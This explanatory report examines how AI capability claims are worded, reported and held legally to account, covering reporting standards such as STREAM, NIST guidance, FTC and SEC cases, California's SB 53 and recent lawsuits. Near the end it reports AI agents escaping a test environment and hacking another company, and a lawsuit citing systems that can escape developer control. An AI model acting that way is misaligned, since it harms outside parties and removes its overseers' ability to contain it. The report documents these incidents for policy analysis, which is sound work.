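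Forecasts can help identify distortion before the outcome is known. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public how AI would affect the US economy. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but only small declines in the share of people in the labour force. If a news story convinced readers that most jobs would vanish by 2030, it would move them away from the median forecast of every group. That would be a reason to suspect distortion, though all five groups could be wrong.

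### When caution becomes complacency

Phrases that play down a result, such as "just a benchmark", also have a narrow and a wide sense. The narrow sense is that the score doesn't establish a general ability, and the wide sense is that the system lacks that ability. Mitchell's warning about benchmark names supports only the narrow sense, because a system may have an ability that its score doesn't establish.

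In mathematics, the confusion can lead people to seriously underestimate AI. Olympiad results in 2025 did not establish that AI had expert mathematical ability, but the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 soon showed that it was wrong to conclude AI was still far from it. People made a similar mistake with the "mirage" argument about emergence when they took a finding about past test scores as reassurance about future systems.

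Sceptical claims can also be out of date when they appear. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that scientists had no hard evidence that AI could do even simple things such as recognise irony. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that warns about superintelligence, replies that AI systems had often been able to do this since at least late 2024. The website promotes a cause, but readers can easily check this point by giving a model some ironic remarks.

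Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a forecast from 14 January 2026. The longest time horizon measured on METR's software tasks was then about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

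Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Horizons now had to double only once more in ten months to reach Cotra's median forecast. They would reach about 60 hours by the end of the year if they kept doubling at METR's rate since 2023, and almost 130 hours at the faster rate since 2024. Cotra raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

Because the 12-hour estimate was so uncertain, Cotra also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take one person weeks or months. METR's tasks are now too easy to test either forecast precisely, but the first was almost certainly too low.

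Cotra's error came from extending a trend, not from dismissive wording, so it doesn't show that such wording makes people complacent. No published experiment seems to have tested how the phrases "just a benchmark" or "a mirage" affect readers. The forecast does show that a cautious estimate can be as wrong as an exaggerated one.

Underestimating AI risk could leave governments unprepared. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that people generally considered transformative AI developments unlikely. The researchers warn that this view might lead to too little investment in long-term safety. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, though the relationship was weak. The survey can't show whether they were better informed or had learned to dismiss claims about AI too readily.

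## Reporting standards for capability claims

Several groups have written standards for reporting the details behind a claim such as "human-level". The most thorough is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting test results in system cards. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, but most of its items would apply to any capability claim.

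### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria. At most 23 apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for tests with a human baseline and those for tests without one. A system card gets one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information has to be in the card itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

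The table shows the criteria that most affect how a developer can word a claim.

| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert" baseline | Number of people, their fields, and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Size of the test | Number of questions the model answered | Size of the original test, and how the developer chose a subset |
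| Human test conditions | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | Incentives, time actually spent, and differences from the AI's test |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for the model's score | Number of test runs, and a margin of error for people's scores |
| What would change the conclusion | Results that would have led to a different one | Whether the developer registered these in advance |

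The sample text that McCaslin and colleagues give for each criterion shows why the details matter. In one sample, 15 experts with doctorates average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 55% would be below the average expert, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The microbiologists in the group average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them. A model that scored 65% on both would be below "expert level" on modifying pathogens and above it on delivering them.

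The test setup can also reverse the comparison with experts. Elsewhere in the sample text, an imaginary model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five answers. If the experts had taken the same test, the developer could truthfully report either that its model was well below their average or that it was slightly above it, depending on which score it used.

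The last criterion in the table limits how far a developer can reinterpret its results afterwards. In the sample, the developer gives two government institutes a list of five warning signs before testing and agrees to raise the model's risk rating if at least three appear. Developers may still change their minds, but they should say so openly, as Anthropic did when it lowered the warning threshold in its virus trial.

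STREAM scores only how well developers report their tests, so a developer can get full marks for a badly designed test if readers have enough information to see that it is bad. The standard also applies only to system cards, while words such as "human-level" often reach the public through announcements and interviews.

### Rewriting "human-level at biology"

Suppose a developer announces: "The model is human-level at biology." With invented figures, a version that follows the criteria in the table might read:

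> The model scored 74% (95% interval 69–79%) on 300 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Fifteen biologists with PhDs averaged 62% (56–68%). Each answered 60 questions in their own specialty and had internet access, which the model lacked. Before testing, we told an outside evaluator that we would not claim a lead smaller than the margin of error. The test involved no physical laboratory work.

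The rules lengthen the original from six words to 61. The developer would still need to explain in the system card how it recruited the biologists, how many times it ran the test and how it prompted the model.

A headline has no room for 61 words, but a shorter version can keep the most important limits: "The model outscored 15 PhD biologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting." This is seven words longer than the original. It leaves out the margin of error but identifies the comparison group and the task, and the word "written" makes clear that nobody watched the model do an experiment.

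### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. All three cards came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows existing reporting practices, not compliance with the standard.

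Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one card, eight of them fully. Individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI's best-reported test partly or fully met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while another of its tests met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No card met the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, describing in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion.

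Missing details can mislead readers of capability reports. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's builders recommend a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version did not show this improvement, so a reader of the system card could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

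Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But the comparison breaks one of STREAM's own rules of thumb, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. This makes Gemini look better than a matched test would. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch under their chart but not in the sentence that reports the result.

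The grades also depend partly on judgment. All three graders had helped write STREAM, and only one of them made the first assessment of Gemini's card, though they explained their grades in writing and invited each company to object.

There is little evidence on later compliance, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for the system cards of 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a survey of what companies disclose, offers some support. For one system card's cybersecurity tests, the survey lists 23 private hacking challenges, simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, and the tools the model could use.

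Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 published cutoff scores for many tests, but no rule for combining the results. Readers could tell what a result on each of those tests meant to Anthropic, but not which combination of results would have changed its conclusion.

### NIST's draft guidance

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as covering how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. According to Executive Gov, a news site about US government, the draft recommends confidence intervals and warns against generalising beyond what a test measured. It applies to many more subjects than STREAM does, but it is voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST had apparently not published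 a final version by early December.

A related NIST report, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A margin of error can refer to either one. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right. Its accuracy on that benchmark is 80%, with no uncertainty. If the questions are a random sample of a larger subject, its accuracy on the subject could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. When a developer repeats the test many times and reports a tiny margin of error, that margin applies only to the benchmark, but a claim about "biology" depends on the model's accuracy across the whole subject.

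Two responses asked NIST to add to the draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. A second model that gets each of the 100 questions right four times out of five would also score about 80%. Users could learn which questions to trust the first model with, but the second could get any of them wrong. NIST wrote the guidance mainly for the technical staff who run tests, but the Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that people without technical training also use evaluation results, for example in insurance. In July 2026, NIST released separate draft templates for public-facing AI documents, which might be a better place for rules about announcements.

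### AEF-1 and who gets to word the result

STREAM and AI 800-2 cover the contents of a report, while AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the outsiders who test models. Its full title is "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". METR, whose staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM, describes AEF-1 as a standard on independence, access and transparency.

These conditions affect wording because whoever controls the report can choose between "found no evidence of" and "could not rule out". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that developers usually control the terms of outside evaluations because they invite or hire the evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but disputes soon followed over publishing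 the findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that such evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are too weak because they omit recent employment at the company under test and pending job offers from it, and cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. This last problem is the hardest to fix, since any company that can choose its evaluators can also stop choosing them. Evaluators can partly address it by publishing separately. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, releases its own report alongside the developer's to prevent its findings from being taken out of context.

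### Disclosing a benchmark's age and saturation

Even a perfectly reported score can come from a test that no longer measures anything useful. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes that companies using benchmarks to show regulatory compliance should disclose each benchmark's age, how saturated it is and the date of its last substantial update. They would also have to disclose how difficult the questions are, who wrote the hardest ones and whether anyone has checked for contamination.

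They support this with a simple model in which a score is *s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*, where *q* is the system's true quality, *ξ* is bias from problems such as contamination, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the benchmark's validity. If *B* halves, the noise term doubles, so a typical error of two points becomes four. Questions contribute most to *B* when their difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, so *B* falls as models improve unless someone adds harder questions.

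Publishing the questions would speed up this decline because developers could train on them. Esposito and Zhang therefore want companies to keep current questions secret but publish the procedures. The model assumes that open procedures lead to better tests, so it explains the argument without proving it.

"Saturation status" also needs a definition, or companies will choose a convenient one. Changing one setting in Akhtar and colleagues' formula moves Math-500 from "very high" saturation to "low". It would be safer to require companies to report the number of questions, the date of the last change and the five best scores, so that readers could judge saturation for themselves.

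### What medicine shows about checklists

Medical researchers have used a comparable checklist, CONSORT, since 1996. It lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. One item is allocation concealment, which means that the person enrolling patients cannot know which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, a doctor could steer healthier patients towards the new drug.

Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed the checklist looked more complete on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. In those journals, 45% of trial reports adequately described allocation concealment, compared with 22% in other journals. The checklist may not explain all of the difference, because better journals may also be more likely to endorse it, and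 few of the evaluations adjusted for this.

Progress was also slow. Hopewell, Dutton and colleagues (2010) found that the share of all trial reports describing allocation concealment rose from 18% in 2000 to 25% in 2006. Ten years after CONSORT appeared, three-quarters of reports still omitted this detail, which takes one sentence to report. STREAM is likely to improve reporting, but medicine's experience with CONSORT gives little reason to expect full compliance with a voluntary standard.

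A checklist for research papers may not change what the public reads. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested a more direct approach in *Claims of causality in health news*, published in *BMC Medicine*. Nine press offices at journals, universities and research funders submitted 312 health press releases, which the researchers randomly assigned to four groups. For one group, they suggested matching headlines and main claims to the strength of the evidence, with cautious verbs for studies that had found only a correlation. For another, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received neither.

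The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories. They analysed the results by the group each release had been assigned to, and again by what the final release said.

| Outcome in the news | By assigned group | By what the release said |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% against 52% | 60% against 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% against 60% | 67% against 39% |
| Story included a statement about cause | 15% against 10% | 20% against 0% |

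The differences between the assigned groups were small, partly because press officers also made many releases in the control group more cautious. The last column shows much larger differences, but the groups it compares were not randomly assigned. Careful press officers might, for example, tend to work with careful reporters. The trial is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect.

The results are more useful for judging whether caution reduces news coverage. Releases assigned to have matching headlines and claims got coverage 55% of the time, the same as the others. Those assigned to have a statement about cause got coverage 53% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. The results don't rule out a modest loss of coverage, but they don't support the fear that journalists ignore careful releases.

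The last column also suggests putting a limitation in the headline and main claim rather than in a separate statement. Four out of five news stories left out a release's separate statement about cause, but most news headlines were careful when the release's headline and main claim were. For AI, this favours replacing "human-level at biology" with the 13-word version over keeping the phrase and adding a footnote. AI companies may be less willing than university press offices to follow this advice.

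### Proofs that carry their own check

Some claims about AI in mathematics need no reporting checklist, because a program called Lean can check each step of a proof written in its formal language. If the proof passes, the theorem is true regardless of how the AI system found the proof. Readers need to confirm only that the formal statement means the same as the English description.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, said about 45% of the manuscripts, roughly 325, came with checkable proof code. Mathematicians had to check the other 400 or so in the traditional way. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

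Each checked proof supports a claim about one theorem. The claim that the model can solve open problems is about a success rate, so readers also need to know how many problems it tried. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them, which is an extraordinary result for open problems. But readers who see only "722 manuscripts" could think the model solved 722 problems, almost twice the number on which it made any progress, and they wouldn't learn about the failed attempts.

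The prompting matters for the same reason as in STREAM. With more attempts per problem, the model might have solved many more, so 9% is better read as a minimum for those problems than as the limit of its ability. The rate could also be very different on easier or harder problems.

### Could developers comply?

Most of the requirements take little effort to meet. McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers and found that many criteria took only a few sentences. Human baselines cost more, but not much for a large developer. In STREAM's example, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours each, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses and recruiting costs. The developer can also reuse the result for later models if the test and conditions stay the same.

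Small companies can instead show that their model scores below a more capable one that is already public. This is reasonable, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each developer argues only that its model is no more dangerous than the current leader, the accepted level of danger can rise with every release.

The need for secrecy is a better reason to leave out some details. A sample question about modifying a virus might help an attacker, and published questions can end up in training data. STREAM allows a developer to redact such material if an independent body sees it and confirms the relevant facts in the system card. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* likewise recommends as much transparency as possible by default, and the UK AI Security Institute says it makes an exception for hazardous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards. None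 of this justifies hiding the number of experts, their qualifications or the margin of error, which would not help an attacker.

Outside confirmation has limits. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic was independent, but readers could not examine most of the evidence behind it.

Developers also release models quickly, and some safety teams have had only hours or days to consider test results. Much of what STREAM requires can be ready long before the results and their interpretation, because a developer knows in advance how many questions a test has, who the experts were and what result would change its mind. STREAM also calls for developers to state how much time their teams had, which would at least make a rushed decision visible. Very rigid templates could slow down unusual tests, and participants at a meeting described by UK AISI left open how flexible templates should be.

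Box-ticking is the most serious practical objection. STREAM is designed to prevent it with specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of vague ones about how the developer built the test. But even a mandatory form can achieve little. In a randomised trial by Hair and colleagues (2019), a journal required some authors to submit a completed checklist from the ARRIVE guidelines for animal research. None of the accepted papers fully complied with the guidelines, whether or not the authors had filled in the form. Only one item, on how the animals were kept, clearly improved.

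In that trial, authors filled in the checklist, but nobody made sure that the paper matched it. A journal can refuse a paper that leaves out required details, but AI developers publish their own system cards without needing an editor's approval. Regulators, large customers and outside evaluators could enforce the requirements instead by refusing to rely on scores reported without those details. Developers that make misleading claims may also face legal penalties.

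## Legal liability for capability claims

Reporting standards are voluntary, but laws against deception cover some claims about AI. In the United States, consumer law covers what a company tells its customers, and securities law covers what it tells investors. Since January 2026, a California law has also covered what the developers of the largest models say about catastrophic risk.

### Claims to customers: DoNotPay and Workado

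The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. Under its substantiation rule, an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, even if the claim turns out to be true.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", a chatbot that wrote legal documents and gave advice. In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check its work. The agency called the "robot lawyer" claim unsubstantiated, so it did not have to show how much worse the chatbot was. It also alleged that two other claims were false or misleading, including that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address.

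DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order also bans it from advertising, without evidence, that a product can perform a professional service like a human. A high score on the bar exam would probably not be enough evidence for such a claim.

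Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. According to the complaint, as described in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had not built the underlying model, whose developers had trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had also never tested whether the tool was as accurate on marketing copy and the other plain text its users usually submitted.

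The 98% figure may have been accurate for academic writing, but Workado claimed it for "all types of text", according to the Federal Register notice (2025). Suppose a publisher uses the tool to check 1,000 articles, 100 of them written by AI, and the tool is equally accurate on AI and human writing. At 98% accuracy, it would flag 116 articles, 98 of them correctly. At 53%, it would flag 476 articles, 53 of them correctly, and people would have written the other 423, nearly nine in ten of those flagged.

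Workado may no longer advertise the accuracy of its AI detection tool without "competent and reliable evidence". The law firm Crowell, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), says the standard for such evidence is still developing but expects it to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

Advertising law offers some protection against strategic polysemy because the FTC judges an ad by what reasonable customers take it to mean. A seller can't escape liability by saying it meant "human-level" in a narrow technical sense. But enforcement is slow. The FTC announced its complaint against DoNotPay at least nine months after the last affected customer subscribed, and a leading AI developer might replace its best model in that time.

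### Claims to investors

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with two investment advisers over "AI washing", or exaggerating the use of AI. Delphia lacked the AI and machine-learning capabilities it had claimed, according to Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC fined Delphia $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted wrongdoing.

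Investigators can check whether a company has the technology it advertises. Claims by frontier developers are harder to judge because their products exist and the dispute is about how capable or dangerous they are. These claims now have more legal weight at Anthropic, which recently became a public company. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and the offering of 980 million shares raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

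To sell shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or is misleading because it omits a material fact. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Buyers generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

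This gives companies a strong reason to disclose risks. Anthropic listed 93 pages of them in its IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a long list can still be unclear about how serious each risk is. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that it contains little about risks to people other than investors. This is partly because the law protects people as investors.

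The word "may" can also mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had presented privacy failures as merely possible after it had already discovered one. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated research. That wording could be misleading if Anthropic had already concluded that it had met the threshold, but no public evidence shows that it had reached that conclusion.

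### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, prohibits developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" to anyone, including the public, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

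The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If an executive sincerely says that a model cannot help anyone make a weapon but has never had it tested, the statement may be in good faith but unreasonable. Repeating a reassuring test result while knowing of a worse one is not acting in good faith.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a harder case. Anthropic stated publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but left out a private estimate that the speedup was just under double. The statement was consistent with the estimate, but SB 53 covers misleading statements as well as false ones. The attorney general would have to show that the omission was important, and Anthropic could reply that its wording was reasonable and that the law allows redactions to protect trade secrets. Anthropic would probably have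 the stronger argument.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the state attorney general to seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers are also banned from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not face this penalty. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill. For a company just above the $500 million revenue limit for large developers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

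California's older consumer laws can be much more expensive to break because penalties apply to each violation. In *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, a trial court found that the company had misstated, minimised or omitted the health risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The court counted 275,195 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, or nearly $344 million in total. An appeals court later reduced this to about $302 million. An AI developer that sent customers many misleading safety assurances could face penalties calculated in a similar way.

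As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied SB 53's false-statement rule, but developers have been accused of breaking other parts of the law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised. Such a failure could breach the law's disclosure requirements even if OpenAI said nothing false.

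In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated and then sued OpenAI on 15 November. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). California's general consumer laws also ban misleading statements, so such a case does not have to rely on SB 53.

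### Companies' own warnings as evidence

On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked for a court order halting the development of more advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the groups consider unlawful, including developing AGI and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control.

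This suit differs from the FTC cases because the nonprofits mostly believe the companies' statements. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists warnings from company leaders and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The nonprofits use the warnings to show that the companies knew of the danger and continued anyway.

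The warnings are weaker evidence of how great the danger is. One is from 2015, years before the models in dispute existed, when Sam Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", then added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Another is Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a personal judgment about a vaguely defined outcome. According to the complaint, Amodei says this threat includes a large biological attack, but the source it cites is a 2023 news story, published two years before he gave the estimate.

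The nonprofits also have evidence that does not depend on predictions, including the Hugging Face attack and other reported intrusions by AI agents. But to sue under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups claim they had to divert resources from other work. The state's Supreme Court has accepted that kind of loss before, but a court would still have to decide whether developing a general technology is an unfair business practice.

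Other cases are closer to ordinary claims of deception. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it misrepresented the safety of ChatGPT, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November.

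### Claims that are hard to challenge

The cases so far suggest that a claim is easiest to challenge when it is specific, testable and made to someone deciding whether to buy or invest. The claims in this table are examples, and the last column is an informed guess, since courts have not ruled on most of them.

| Claim | Audience | Prospect of liability if unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| "98% accurate on all types of text" | Customers | High, because a test can disprove it |
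| "Does the work of a human lawyer" | Customers | High, because the seller needs a comparison with lawyers |
| "Our AI chooses the fund's investments" | Investors | High, if no such system exists |
| "The catastrophic risk is very low" | The public | Moderate under SB 53, but honesty and reasonableness are a defence |
| "The smartest AI you'll ever use" | Customers | Low, because it is probably puffery |
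| "We expect AGI by 2030" | The public | Low, because it is a forecast with no agreed test |
| "Our results suggest emergent reasoning" | Readers of a research paper | Low, because it is a scientific opinion |

Puffery is boasting so vague that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, but context can turn it into a factual claim. In 2000 a US appeals court ruled that a pizza company's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery on its own but became misleading alongside adverts comparing the company's sauce and dough with a rival's. The company still won because the rival had not shown that the claim affected customers' choices. By the same reasoning, "the smartest AI" is probably puffery on a billboard, but might not be above a chart of benchmark scores.

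Opinions and forecasts have some legal protection, even when they turn out to be wrong. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it is mistaken, but it can still be misleading if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company that told investors its risk was "very low" without disclosing that its main evidence was a small staff survey might therefore be liable. Federal law also protects many forecasts by public companies when they come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings.

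Research papers are even harder to challenge. In 2013 a federal appeals court dismissed a false-advertising claim over a journal article comparing lung treatments for premature babies. It held that scientists' conclusions on a disputed question are not grounds for such a claim if the scientists describe their data and methods accurately and have not faked the data. The court also allowed a company to promote the article's findings as long as it did not misrepresent them. An AI developer could therefore quote a paper's cautious conclusion in an advert, but would have a weaker defence if it turned "matches doctors on these scans" into "replaces your doctor".

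### Objections to wider liability

The First Amendment limits how far US lawmakers could extend these rules, because it gives misleading advertising little protection but strongly protects scientific and political debate. SB 53 is more open to challenge than the FTC's rule because it also covers statements in interviews, research papers and testimony. Its defenders can point to its narrow subject and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A law that punished people for wrong predictions about when AGI will arrive would be much harder to defend.

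Vague terms are another problem. If a court banned the development of AGI, as the nonprofits want, it would have to decide when a system meets their definition of matching human intelligence in "most or all cognitive domains", which combines two very different standards. Requiring substantiation partly avoids this difficulty because the company chooses the claim and must have evidence for what customers understand by it. If a company advertises a human-level lawyer, a regulator can ask for its comparison with lawyers without needing a universal definition of "human-level".

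Liability could also discourage companies from talking about danger. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argues that companies already have reasons to avoid the subject, and another replies that a penalty could give them more. The first reader also thinks the penalty is useful as long as companies have to say something detailed about catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid its rule against false statements by staying completely silent.

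The nonprofits' lawsuit gives executives a stronger reason to stay silent, because even honest warnings can become evidence against their companies. The plaintiffs would have had less to quote from an executive who had never mentioned extinction. Courts could reduce this effect by giving more weight to incidents and internal test results than to executives' public guesses about extinction.
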